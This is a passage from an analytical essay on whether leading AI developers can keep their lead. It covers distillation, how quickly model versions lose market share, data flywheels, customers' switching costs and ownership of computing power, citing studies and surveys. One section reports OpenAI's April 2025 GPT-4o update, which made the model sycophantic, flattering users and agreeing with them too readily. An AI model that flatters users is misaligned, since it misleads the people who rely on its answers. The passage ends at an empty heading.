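The autumn of 2026 offered a rough test of whether Chinese developers could keep up without distilling the leading models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, describes how three American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI stepped up action against distillation, and how Anthropic and others tightened their defences. Chinese developers then released no flagship model for more than two months, which some people took as proof that their progress had depended on copying. Moonshot ended the lull in late October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the closest followers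 of the leading models yet.

Moonshot had already said that the gains in K3, the previous model, came from new architecture, not distillation. 佘 treats K3.1 Pro as a clear counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend on distillation. The model counts against the strongest version of that claim, but one release can't settle how much distillation helps. Moonshot could have gathered useful data before defences against distillation tightened, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how well those defences work.

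### Is being a few months behind a commercial problem?

Customers who want the best model tend to switch to newer ones within months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales of 358 model versions on the OpenRouter marketplace from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical frontier version lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its first month on sale, three quarters within twenty weeks and about 96 per cent within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, the developer's own newer versions took a tenth to a third depending on the method, and price cuts had almost no effect.

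A follower four months behind matches a version only after that version has lost about half of its revenue share. In a typical week, the ten best-selling versions took 88 per cent of all paid revenue.

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a model of demand in which customers compare what is on sale at the time. A version loses share at the yearly rate

θ(1 − s)g,

where θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the version's own share of the market, and g is how much the best rivals improve in a year. Every improvement by one company thus reduces the value of all the others' models. With the estimated values, the rate is 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 ≈ 2.78, which leaves a version with e^(−2.78), or 6 per cent, of its original share after a year. The measured losses to other products imply about 8 per cent. The same formula predicts that a developer with 27 per cent of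 the market would keep only an eighth of its share after a year without new releases.

This hurts any leader that relies on an old success, and it also means that the fixed cost recurs with each new version. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60 per cent margin, a version has to reach annual revenue of about three times its development cost within a month of launch to pay for itself. A $1 billion model would need to be earning at a rate of about $3 billion a year almost at once, which is very hard for a company without customers.

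Established developers have an advantage over newcomers because much of what they learn from one model carries over to the next. In the same study, a developer's lead in capability shrank by 40 to 50 per cent a year, far more slowly than any one version lost value. A newcomer has to build up all of this knowledge before its first sale, while an incumbent only has to add to it.

OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, however, and large companies with long contracts probably abandon old models more slowly. The speed also depends on the type of work. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, but doesn't decline in translation. The market also grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so a version still on sale after a year could earn roughly as much on OpenRouter as when it was new, despite its much smaller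 share.

There is a large market for models that are good enough, and followers compete for it on price. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the only model ahead of it at the time, and cost half as much. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive, automated work.

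Competition from open-weight models limits what the leaders can charge. Goldstein and Salib observe that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do, and that these tasks keep changing as followers improve. But they are probably also the most profitable part of the market, judging by the much higher revenue per token of closed models.

### Who can keep paying?

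Investors have so far covered the difference between what frontier developers spend and what they earn. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic's initial public offering in November was the largest on record, with a base offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. But OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, almost half of what it had raised in February.

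Goldstein and Salib see this flow of money as a sign that the market is open. In 2017, Google looked like the future monopolist. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had more money and computers than any start-up. Investors backed OpenAI and Anthropic anyway, and both overtook Google. This shows that a dominant company can lose its lead, but those challengers started when a competitive model cost far less. A company founded today would need billions before it could show investors that its models were good.

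Some of the money comes from companies that sell chips and cloud computing to the start-ups they fund. Goldstein and Salib reply that these investors do not control the start-ups outright and that Microsoft and OpenAI often quarrel. Even so, the backers a newcomer needs may already have a large stake in its competitors.

This source of money can also disappear. In the week of Anthropic's share sale, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10 per cent, its worst week since 2020. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, argues that more expensive capital would make the industry more disciplined, and that the technology can thrive while many of its investors lose money. China offers some support for this. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, notes that an index of Chinese AI and technology shares fell 40 per cent even as Chinese models gained users around the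 world.

Even if the technology survives a crash, fewer companies may control it. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that companies with other sources of profit can lose money on AI for years, while a developer that depends on investors has to stop when they stop funding it.

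Large companies were already absorbing smaller ones before any crash. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think that the rising cost of frontier models was an important factor in all three deals.

A crash would also hurt the likely buyers, though. The European Central Bank found that AI spending had pushed most of the American hyperscalers into negative free cash flow in 2026, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in (reported by Croucher). They increasingly borrow to cover the gap. Google or Microsoft could probably still outlast a developer that has no other business, but they might have less money to buy it.

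Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could also go on using and adapting it after the company that made it failed. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that, if the bubble burst, these models could be useful to later businesses in the way abandoned infrastructure might be. How long they stayed competitive would depend on how fast the surviving companies improved their own models. If a crash halved the pace of improvement, Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that a version would keep about 25 per cent of its share after a year instead of 6 per cent. That would give people who rely on old open models more time, but it would do the same for whichever company was ahead when funding ran out.

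## Does data from users make the leading models better?

Even a rival that can pay for training may lack the leader's records of how customers use its product. A data flywheel is a loop in which users produce data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. If the loop is strong, the company with the most users keeps extending its lead. Research on web search has found that user data improve results, mostly for rare queries, but that better results bring in few extra users. The evidence for AI models is more limited, and it is strongest for coding tools.

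### How the loop works

To improve a model, data from users first has to show whether the product helped them. A click on a search result or an accepted line of code shows this roughly. Most chatbot conversations end without any such feedback, and a user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up.

The developer then needs permission to train on the signal, and the data must contain something that it can't get more cheaply elsewhere. The economists Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of x.ai, whose software arranged meetings by email. x.ai needed examples of people negotiating a time with a software agent, and its founder pointed out that Google's vast stores of email and calendars, which looked like a threat to the company, held none.

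Training on the data must also improve something that customers value. A television can record everything its owner watches, but people choose televisions for picture quality and screen size, so better recommendations sell few extra televisions. Finally, customers have to notice the improvement and switch because of it before rivals copy it. Distillation makes improvements easier to copy in AI models than in most products.

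Even if users' data improve a product and the improvement attracts more users, this loop fades when each extra piece of data adds less than the one before. Suppose a product has 1 million users, a good review brings 100,000 more, and each point of quality attracts 110,000 users. If the data from every 100,000 users add one point, the newcomers attract 110,000 people, who attract 121,000, and so on. If quality instead rises by one point only when the number of users doubles, the first 100,000 newcomers add log₂(1.1) ≈ 0.14 points, which attracts about 15,000 people.

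| Round | New users, constant returns | New users, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 110,000 | 15,100 |
| 2 | 121,000 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 133,100 | 300 |

The loop feeds itself only if

(quality gained per extra user) × (users gained per point of quality) > 1.

With constant returns, the product of the two is always 1.1. With diminishing returns, it is 110,000 / (0.69 × U), where U is the number of users, and it falls below 1 at about 159,000 users. The loop can therefore help a young product grow quickly but do little for a large one. A leader with ten times as many users as its rival would be log₂(10) = 3.3 points ahead, and its lead would stay the same if both companies doubled in size.

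### Hagiu and Wright's model

A leader with more data can still lose, because a rival can sell below cost to attract users and learn from them. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled this contest between an incumbent and an entrant. Before subtracting the price, a customer values firm i's product at

s_i + f_i(N_i),

where s_i is its value without any user data, N_i is the number of periods in which the firm has already sold it, and f_i is the value that the resulting data add. In each period, all customers buy from the firm that offers them the better deal. Each firm decides how much money to lose now for the sake of data that will earn profits later.

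One firm wins every period in this model. It is the firm with the higher score on

s_i + (1 − δ) × [f_i(N_i) + δ f_i(N_i + 1) + δ² f_i(N_i + 2) + …].

The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a pound of profit in the next period. The score therefore includes both what the firm has learned and what it could still learn.

In this example, δ = 0.9 and the two products would be equally good without data. The incumbent has learned all it can from its data, which raises its score from 0 to 5. The entrant has no data, so it starts at 0.

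| What the entrant can learn | Entrant's score | Extra quality it needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per period, up to 5 | 3.69 | 1.31 |
| All 5 points from its first period of sales | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 point per period, up to 8 | 5.13 | none |

The incumbent's data protect it much less if an entrant can gather the useful part quickly. In the last row, the entrant starts with a product five points worse but still wins because it can eventually learn more, perhaps thanks to a better algorithm. It also needs patient investors, because at δ = 0.8 its score falls to 3.33 and it loses.

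The entrant can win only if a lower price can make up for its worse product. If both products had to be free, customers would choose the better one each day and the entrant would never get any data. Free chatbots come close to this case, though a newcomer can still offer higher usage limits.

So far the example assumes learning across users, in which data from some customers improve the product for everyone. Google Maps predicts traffic better for each driver when more drivers use it. A smart thermostat mostly learns about one household, which doesn't help the company sell thermostats to other households. But learning about one user makes that user slower to leave, and a chatbot's memory of past conversations may have the same effect.

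Products that combine both kinds of learning are the hardest to challenge. People who expect to stay with a product want the one that others will choose, because it will improve fastest. Expectations can therefore help decide the winner, as Arthur argued. Hagiu and Wright think that Google probably benefits from this in search, even though Bing is free to try. But they point out in *Data-enabled learning* that data usually create weaker network effects than direct connections between users do.

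### Evidence from web search

Search engines have collected clicks for decades, so researchers can measure how much this data improves results. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz ran 5,000 queries from German users through the same algorithm twelve times, using between 0.1 and 100 per cent of its data on past searches. Several hundred people then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

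For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20 per cent of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. Rare queries, which people typed roughly once a week, made up 74 per cent of the traffic. Cliqz's results for these were still improving when it used all its data, but Google's were much better. The experiment could not show whether more data would have closed the whole gap, and Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was going out of business.

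Data about each person can also make the data about each query more useful. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found this in Yahoo's logs of about 80 million searches by 29 million users in the summer of 2010. Results for a query improved faster if Yahoo already had more data on the people searching for it, probably because it could match them with earlier users who had similar tastes. Estimates that count only past searches may therefore understate the advantage of a company with long records of its users.

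*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses Bing's internal logs to estimate the value of data. As a query goes from 1 past search to 5,000, the share of searches that lead to a click rises by 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point for each doubling. The Yahoo study suggests 3 to 5 points over the same range. The 2026 paper also estimates that with Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. This estimate is the most speculative part of the work, because it extrapolates from new queries to queries that people have typed far more often.

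The small gain for Bing is consistent with the Cliqz experiment, because Bing already has a great deal of data. At half a point per doubling, a newcomer with a thousandth of the leader's data would be ten doublings, or about five points, behind. Lack of data may therefore do more to keep out new search engines than to hold back the second-largest one.

Allcott and colleagues also tested whether better results attract users, in a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users. They offered some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks and, for some of them, secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

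Trying Bing had a larger effect. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2 per cent chose Bing. Of those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33 per cent chose to keep it afterwards. Many of them said it was better than they had expected.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to simulate the American desktop market, where Google has 88.9 per cent of searches and Bing has the rest. Google's share did not change when they gave Bing all of Google's click data, but it fell to 75.8 per cent when they instead removed users' inertia and mistaken beliefs about quality. In this market, the weakest step in the flywheel appears to be the one from a better product to more use. That step may be stronger in AI, since the OpenRouter customers in the previous section moved to better models within months.

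### Does reinforcement learning make users unnecessary?

Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them on more human-written text. Since then, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a difficult problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

Goldstein and Salib argue that having more users now does little to improve a developer's models. Developers compete instead to invent good problems and to build virtual environments in which models can practise, so user data are "to a first approximation, irrelevant". Goldstein and Salib allow that users might matter again for physical work. To learn an electrician's job, for example, a model without a capable robot might have to watch a person by video and tell them what to do. But the developer might well pay that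 person to teach the model, in which case the data would not really come from a customer.

The argument is most convincing for mathematics and for programming tasks that come with tests. A program can't easily check whether a letter is tactful or a business plan is sensible, so developers still need human judgement for such work, though they can buy some of it from experts. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* concludes that data do not currently keep competitors out of generative AI, but adds that larger and more complex models may need more human feedback, from a more varied group of people.

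Building practice environments for AI models takes skilled engineers and a lot of computing power. If these environments replace user data, a newcomer can start improving its models without millions of customers, but it will need more money.

Live products can also serve as practice environments. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, the company described how it trained Tab by reinforcement learning on users' reactions. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns the model 0.75 and a rejected one costs it 0.25, while staying silent earns nothing. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

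0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor could release a new version and collect enough reactions for the next round of training in about two hours, because Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

Cursor's new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but dismissed far fewer bad ones. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can use data from users to improve a product. It doesn't show that a rival with 40 million requests a day would end up with a worse product, because that rival might just need a day to collect what Cursor collects in two hours.

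### When user ratings make a model worse

A programmer's choice to accept a suggested line of code is a fairly reliable signal, because the programmer has to work with the result. Ratings of conversations are less reliable. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days.

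OpenAI published an account of the episode that May, saying the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in tests before its release, including a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

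More users can't correct this kind of error. If ratings differ from an answer's true quality by a systematic error b and a random error with variance σ², the average of n independent ratings has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

Data from more users (a larger n) reduces the random error in an estimate of answer quality, σ²/n, but not the squared bias, b², that arises when users like answers that are wrong. A company with a billion users can therefore measure very precisely what people like and still not know which answers are right.

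Goldstein and Salib cite the episode as a sign that the returns on user data diminish and probably turn negative beyond some point. The episode is weak evidence for this, because the trouble came from how much weight OpenAI gave the ratings, not from how many it had. OpenAI described the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### What developers may train on

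Contracts also limit how much user data AI companies can train on, especially data from valuable business work. Policies that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 let them train on consumers' conversations if users left the relevant setting on. By default, neither company trained on data from business customers or from software that used its models through an API. Google had a similar rule for paying users of its Gemini API.

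Anthropic's sales to businesses can grow quickly without giving it much more training data, unless those customers agree to share their data. OpenAI sells more to consumers, but consumers' conversations end in a clear success or failure less often than businesses' do.

The limits also depend on company policy, which can change. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data are generated and who can use them, more than from large existing datasets. A developer whose agents work inside thousands of companies would be well placed to gain that control, even if it trains on none of their data today. As Hovenkamp notes, a company with several AI products can also use data from one to improve the others, which a newcomer with a single product cannot do.

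### Which products have a strong flywheel?

The loop is strongest when data go out of date quickly or have no good substitute. Traffic changes by the minute, so a map with few drivers can't catch up by buying last year's records. A new video service can't buy TikTok's record of what each user likes to watch. In speech recognition, the loop has weakened. Programs once had to learn each user's voice, but developers can now train them in advance on existing recordings, and many companies offer such programs.

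| Product | What more user data add | Strength of the flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic maps | Fresh information that nobody can buy later | Strong |
| Video recommendations | Records of taste with few substitutes | Strong |
| Web search | Better answers to rare queries | Strong against very small rivals, weak against Bing |
| Smart thermostats | Little after the first weeks in a home | Weak |
| General chatbots | Feedback on style, often biased | Weak so far |
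| Code completion | Frequent and fairly reliable feedback | Improves the product, but advantage over rivals unproven |
| AI agents | Examples of rare failures in real work | Unproven |

Agents are the most uncertain case, because small gains in accuracy can be worth a lot to their users. Hagiu and Wright argue that driver-assistance systems need a moderate amount of driving data to reach 90 per cent accuracy and far more to reach 99.99 per cent, but that most of the value lies in the last few percentage points because mistakes can kill people. Small gains also matter for agents because errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that completes each of 20 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time finishes the whole task without an error in 82 per cent of cases. At 99.9 per cent per step, it does so in 98 per cent of cases.

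Data on the unusual situations in which agents fail could therefore stay valuable long after data on ordinary tasks stop helping. A developer with many customers would see more of these failures. But once engineers know about a type of failure, they may be able to build a practice environment that produces thousands of similar cases, and a rival could do the same after seeing only a few. Developers could measure how much the number of users matters by repeating the Cliqz experiment with an agent, training copies of the same model on different amounts of user data and comparing how often the copies fail.

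## How easily can users and businesses change provider?

A company can keep its lead even without better data if its customers find it hard to leave. Most customers of AI companies can still leave fairly easily, and many businesses buy from two or three providers at once. But large organisations are slow to replace a model that works, and many consumers stay with the chatbot they know.

### Do chatbots have network effects?

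People join a social network because other people are on it. Someone who leaves Facebook without their friends loses touch with them, even if the new network is better. But a chatbot that drafts letters is about as useful to each user whether it has a thousand other users or a billion, apart from any improvement that comes from their data.

Asoni, Farronato and colleagues conclude in *Contested Ground* (2025) that AI has not yet developed the network effects that helped earlier internet platforms take over their markets, because most AI tools serve one person at a time. They add that answers cost money to produce, so the best models are not free and a newcomer can compete on price. Farronato has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic, and the other three authors have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases.

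Network effects could still develop. If a team keeps its documents, instructions and past conversations in one provider's workspace, a member who switches to another chatbot loses access to colleagues' work. This effect is mostly confined to a single organisation, so a rival can win customers one company at a time, unlike a new social network.

Software makers have a reason to write add-ons first for the chatbot with the most users, and those add-ons could attract more users, as happened with programs for personal computers. The advantage is much smaller if the same add-on works with every chatbot.

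AI agents may also begin to deal with one another. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, examines agents that search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf, and argues that much depends on whether they operate within one platform or across several. If a shop's agent accepted orders only from agents from the same provider, customers would gain from choosing the provider that most shops used. That advantage would disappear if any agent could deal with any other, just as people can email each other across providers.

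### How much is a chatbot's memory worth?

Many chatbots store details from past conversations, and a user who switches to another may have to start again. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated the value of one of these details, the user's taste in answers. They used about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models, to estimate how much tastes differ over such things as accuracy, length and tables.

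They then simulated a service that gets answers from ten models and shows the user one. If the service chose the answer based on the question alone, users would prefer it to the best single model's answer 54 per cent of the time. If the service also considered each user's tastes, the figure would be 65 per cent.

However, a rival could learn these tastes quickly. In the simulation, 40 comparisons by a user gave 58 per cent of the extra benefit. Describing the user's tastes in the prompt worked about as well as choosing between ten models. On the same 100 questions, the win rates were 68 per cent for the description and 65 per cent for the choice of model. People who can describe what they like in a paragraph can therefore take much of this benefit with them when they switch.

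These win rates are predictions from past votes, and about two fifths of the gain from describing tastes came from links in the answers. The study also leaves out facts about the user. A record of a long illness or a half-finished novel would take far longer to rebuild than a preference for short answers, unless the provider let the user export it, either by choice or because the law required it.

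### What ties a business to one model?

A programmer can often switch a company's software to a different model in minutes, but making the new model work well takes longer. Engineers may have to revise the prompts they wrote to suit the old model and the tests they wrote to catch its usual mistakes. An agent also needs access to the company's databases and other systems, and the security team has to approve that access again for a new provider.

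A company that has committed to spend a certain amount with a cloud provider may not save money by switching to a cheaper model elsewhere, because it still owes the amount it promised. But such a commitment doesn't always tie the company to one model. Demirer and colleagues note that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models, whereas Gemini is available only from Google.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-period economic model of how experience with a provider favours staying with it. In the first period, a business builds a product on the only AI model available. It pays the developer for each unit of use and does an amount of work, Q₁, to adapt the AI model. More work makes the product better, so people use it more.

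In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable model at a low fee. The business compares what it would cost to reach a given quality Q with each:

- staying costs cQ² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]
- switching costs cQ² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]

Here c sets the general cost of adaptation, and k measures how much experience with the old model reduces the cost of further work on it. The first developer's openness, η₁, covers the model weights, documentation and tools that it makes available in the first period. These make its own model easier to adapt, but the business can reuse some of them with the rival's model. In the second period, both developers choose the same openness, η₂, and charge the same low fee, so the business stays if

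kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

A business stays with its old model if its experience with that model saves it at least as much as the public material would save it on the new one.

The first developer plans for this when it sets its fee and openness. The table applies the model to values from one of Xu and colleagues' examples, where the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can be at most 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | First fee | Openness (η₁) | Adaptation work (Q₁) | Second period |
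|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Business switches |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Business stays |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Business stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the customer would cost too much, so the developer charges a high fee and earns what it can before the customer leaves. When learning is stronger, the developer keeps the fee high but withholds material that would help the rival. When learning is stronger still, it charges little at first so that the customer builds up experience, much as banks offer students free accounts.

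### The openness trap

Xu and colleagues show that requiring developers to be fully open, as a remedy for lock-in, can backfire. At k = 0.26, a fully open developer can't keep the business as a customer, so it has no reason to offer a low fee. It raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and the business cuts its adaptation work in the first period from 5.4 to 3.1. In the second period the business does slightly better, because the rival's model is now easier to adapt. Over both periods, the combined gains of developers, business and consumers fall by about 3 per cent, the kind of loss that Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

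In this example, the trap appears only in a narrow range of k, from about 0.257 to 0.267, where the analysis stops. At k = 0.20, the same requirement makes society better off, because the developer was already charging the high fee.

The lock-in and the trap both depend on customers having experience that is useful with only one developer's models. If some of that experience carries over to the rival's model, the developer has more difficulty keeping the customer, and the trap can disappear. If all of it carried over, it would no longer give the customer a reason to stay. A company that has learned what a good answer looks like can probably use that knowledge with any model, but it may need to rewrite tests designed around one model's typical failures.

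Xu and colleagues assume that the two AI models are equally capable, so their analysis can't explain customers who leave for a much better one. They also don't estimate k for real businesses. They suggest giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing how much work new tasks take them with that model and with a rival's.

### Consumers

Using a second chatbot costs a consumer little, and many people do so. Pew Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 44 per cent used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 17 per cent Microsoft's Copilot and 6 per cent Anthropic's Claude (*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026). The shares for all seven chatbots in the survey add up to 116 per cent. Since only about half of adults used any chatbot, users had more than two on average,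 although some may have used the second one rarely.

ChatGPT's share of users is slowly falling. It dropped below half worldwide for the first time in March 2026 and was 46.4 per cent at the end of May, against 27.7 for Gemini and 10.3 for Claude. These estimates, reported in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, come from Sensor Tower, which sells data on app use. YouGov polling of American users, reported in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, found a similar change. Between February and July, the share who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points to 33.7 per cent, while the share who preferred Gemini rose by 6.8 points to 18.2. New users, rather than people switching, may account for part of the shift, and Google can place Gemini in products that people already use.

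Habit probably keeps people using ChatGPT more than any obstacle to leaving does. PYMNTS (2026) found that heavy users try several chatbots, while lighter users tend to settle on a familiar one. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* goes further and concludes that most people start with one and stop there. As evidence, it reports that of 840 people who had used a dedicated AI platform, 83 per cent had used ChatGPT, 48 per cent Gemini and 30 per cent Copilot. But those figures add up to 161 per cent, so at least three in ten of these people must have used more than one.

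### Software developers

Developers who buy models through a marketplace can switch most easily. One such marketplace, OpenRouter, lets an app use a single connection to switch between all the models on offer, for a fee of about 5 per cent. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once, and that the use of a new model levelled off within weeks of its release. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, though, so their behaviour is weak evidence about developers who have built their products around one provider.

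Few users and businesses seem to change provider because of price alone. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that models costing 10 per cent less had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This comparison understates the effect of price, because expensive models are often better. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. When a host cut its price by 10 per cent, its use rose by a little over 10 per cent, which is still a small response when the model is identical. However, hosts differ in speed and reliability, and the estimate covers only short-run changes. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and one at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

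Programmers have also changed their tools quickly. GitHub Copilot and Cursor were established before Anthropic released Claude Code, yet the three now have roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*.

### Businesses and large organisations

Most surveys find that organisations use several models. In Asoni and colleagues' survey of May 2025, 80 per cent of the organisations that used AI did so, and 38 per cent used four or more. But only 0.5 per cent of the people invited took part, and keen users of AI were probably more likely to answer. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at very large companies, 81 per cent of whom were using or testing at least three families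 of models. Wang, Kahl and Xu, who wrote it, work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI.

A company that tries several models may still rely on one. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms using models through Microsoft's Azure cloud used only one in a given month. For most of the others, a single model accounted for over 90 per cent of use. The data end in June 2025, when Azure's customers mainly used OpenAI's models, and don't include what the same firms bought elsewhere.

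Large organisations also seem slow to replace a provider. BigDATAwire reported a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which 11 per cent of teams had changed provider within a year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. Wang and colleagues believe switching costs are rising, and report that many companies keep older OpenAI models because they still work well enough. Of the executives they surveyed, 65 per cent preferred to buy AI products from established suppliers where possible, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing.

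Payment records show businesses adding providers faster than they drop them. Ramp, which sells company cards and spending software, tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, the April figures from Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), and the October figures from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Ramp reported customer overlap directly only for January, but its other figures imply the overlap for April and October.

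| Share of businesses, 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay both |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% | 16% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | about 23% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | at least 28% |

In January, 79 per cent of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI. Each company was losing about 4 per cent of its business customers a month, which would come to 39 per cent over a year. Ramp concluded that businesses were adding Anthropic rather than leaving OpenAI for it. In May, Ramp reported that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Replacement may therefore have become more common, unless that figure includes customers who kept their old vendor.

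Ramp counts the businesses that pay a provider, not how much they use it, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes. It also misses many companies that get Gemini as part of Google's office software. Spending is concentrated, with 1 per cent of businesses supplying 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive through Ramp's customers. Kharazian describes this 1 per cent as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Such companies can probably change models faster than an old bank or manufacturer, so slow switching by most large organisations may protect less of the leaders' revenue than the surveys suggest.

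## Does owning or reserving computing power keep the leaders ahead?

Customers who are free to leave can only switch to a rival that has enough chips to serve them. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI computing power, yet two of the developers with the best models, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of theirs. Owning chips has therefore mattered less than being able to pay to use them. The leaders' main advantage is that they can sign long contracts, which cost much less per chip than the short ones a newcomer can usually get.

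### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers had 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. To add up different chips, it converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, based on how many simple calculations each can do per second. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, counts as about 2.3 H100s. A chip's actual performance varies with the task, so the totals are approximate.

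These figures count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of how much computing power five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Best estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
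| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, but Google and Meta don't say how they divide their chips between AI models and everything else. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. About half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, and it needs some of the rest for search and advertising. Meta owned about 2.3 million, more than OpenAI rented, but used many of them to choose which posts and adverts people see.

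The best estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million chips. The world had between 12 and 16 million in operation, depending on how long companies take to install new ones, so the five developers used between 38 and 51 per cent of them.

Owning computing power hasn't been enough to produce the best models. Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest owners, but Epoch AI judges their in-house AI labs to be much less advanced than Google's. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the computing power it used, and it was probably fifth in use.

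### How revenue turns into capacity

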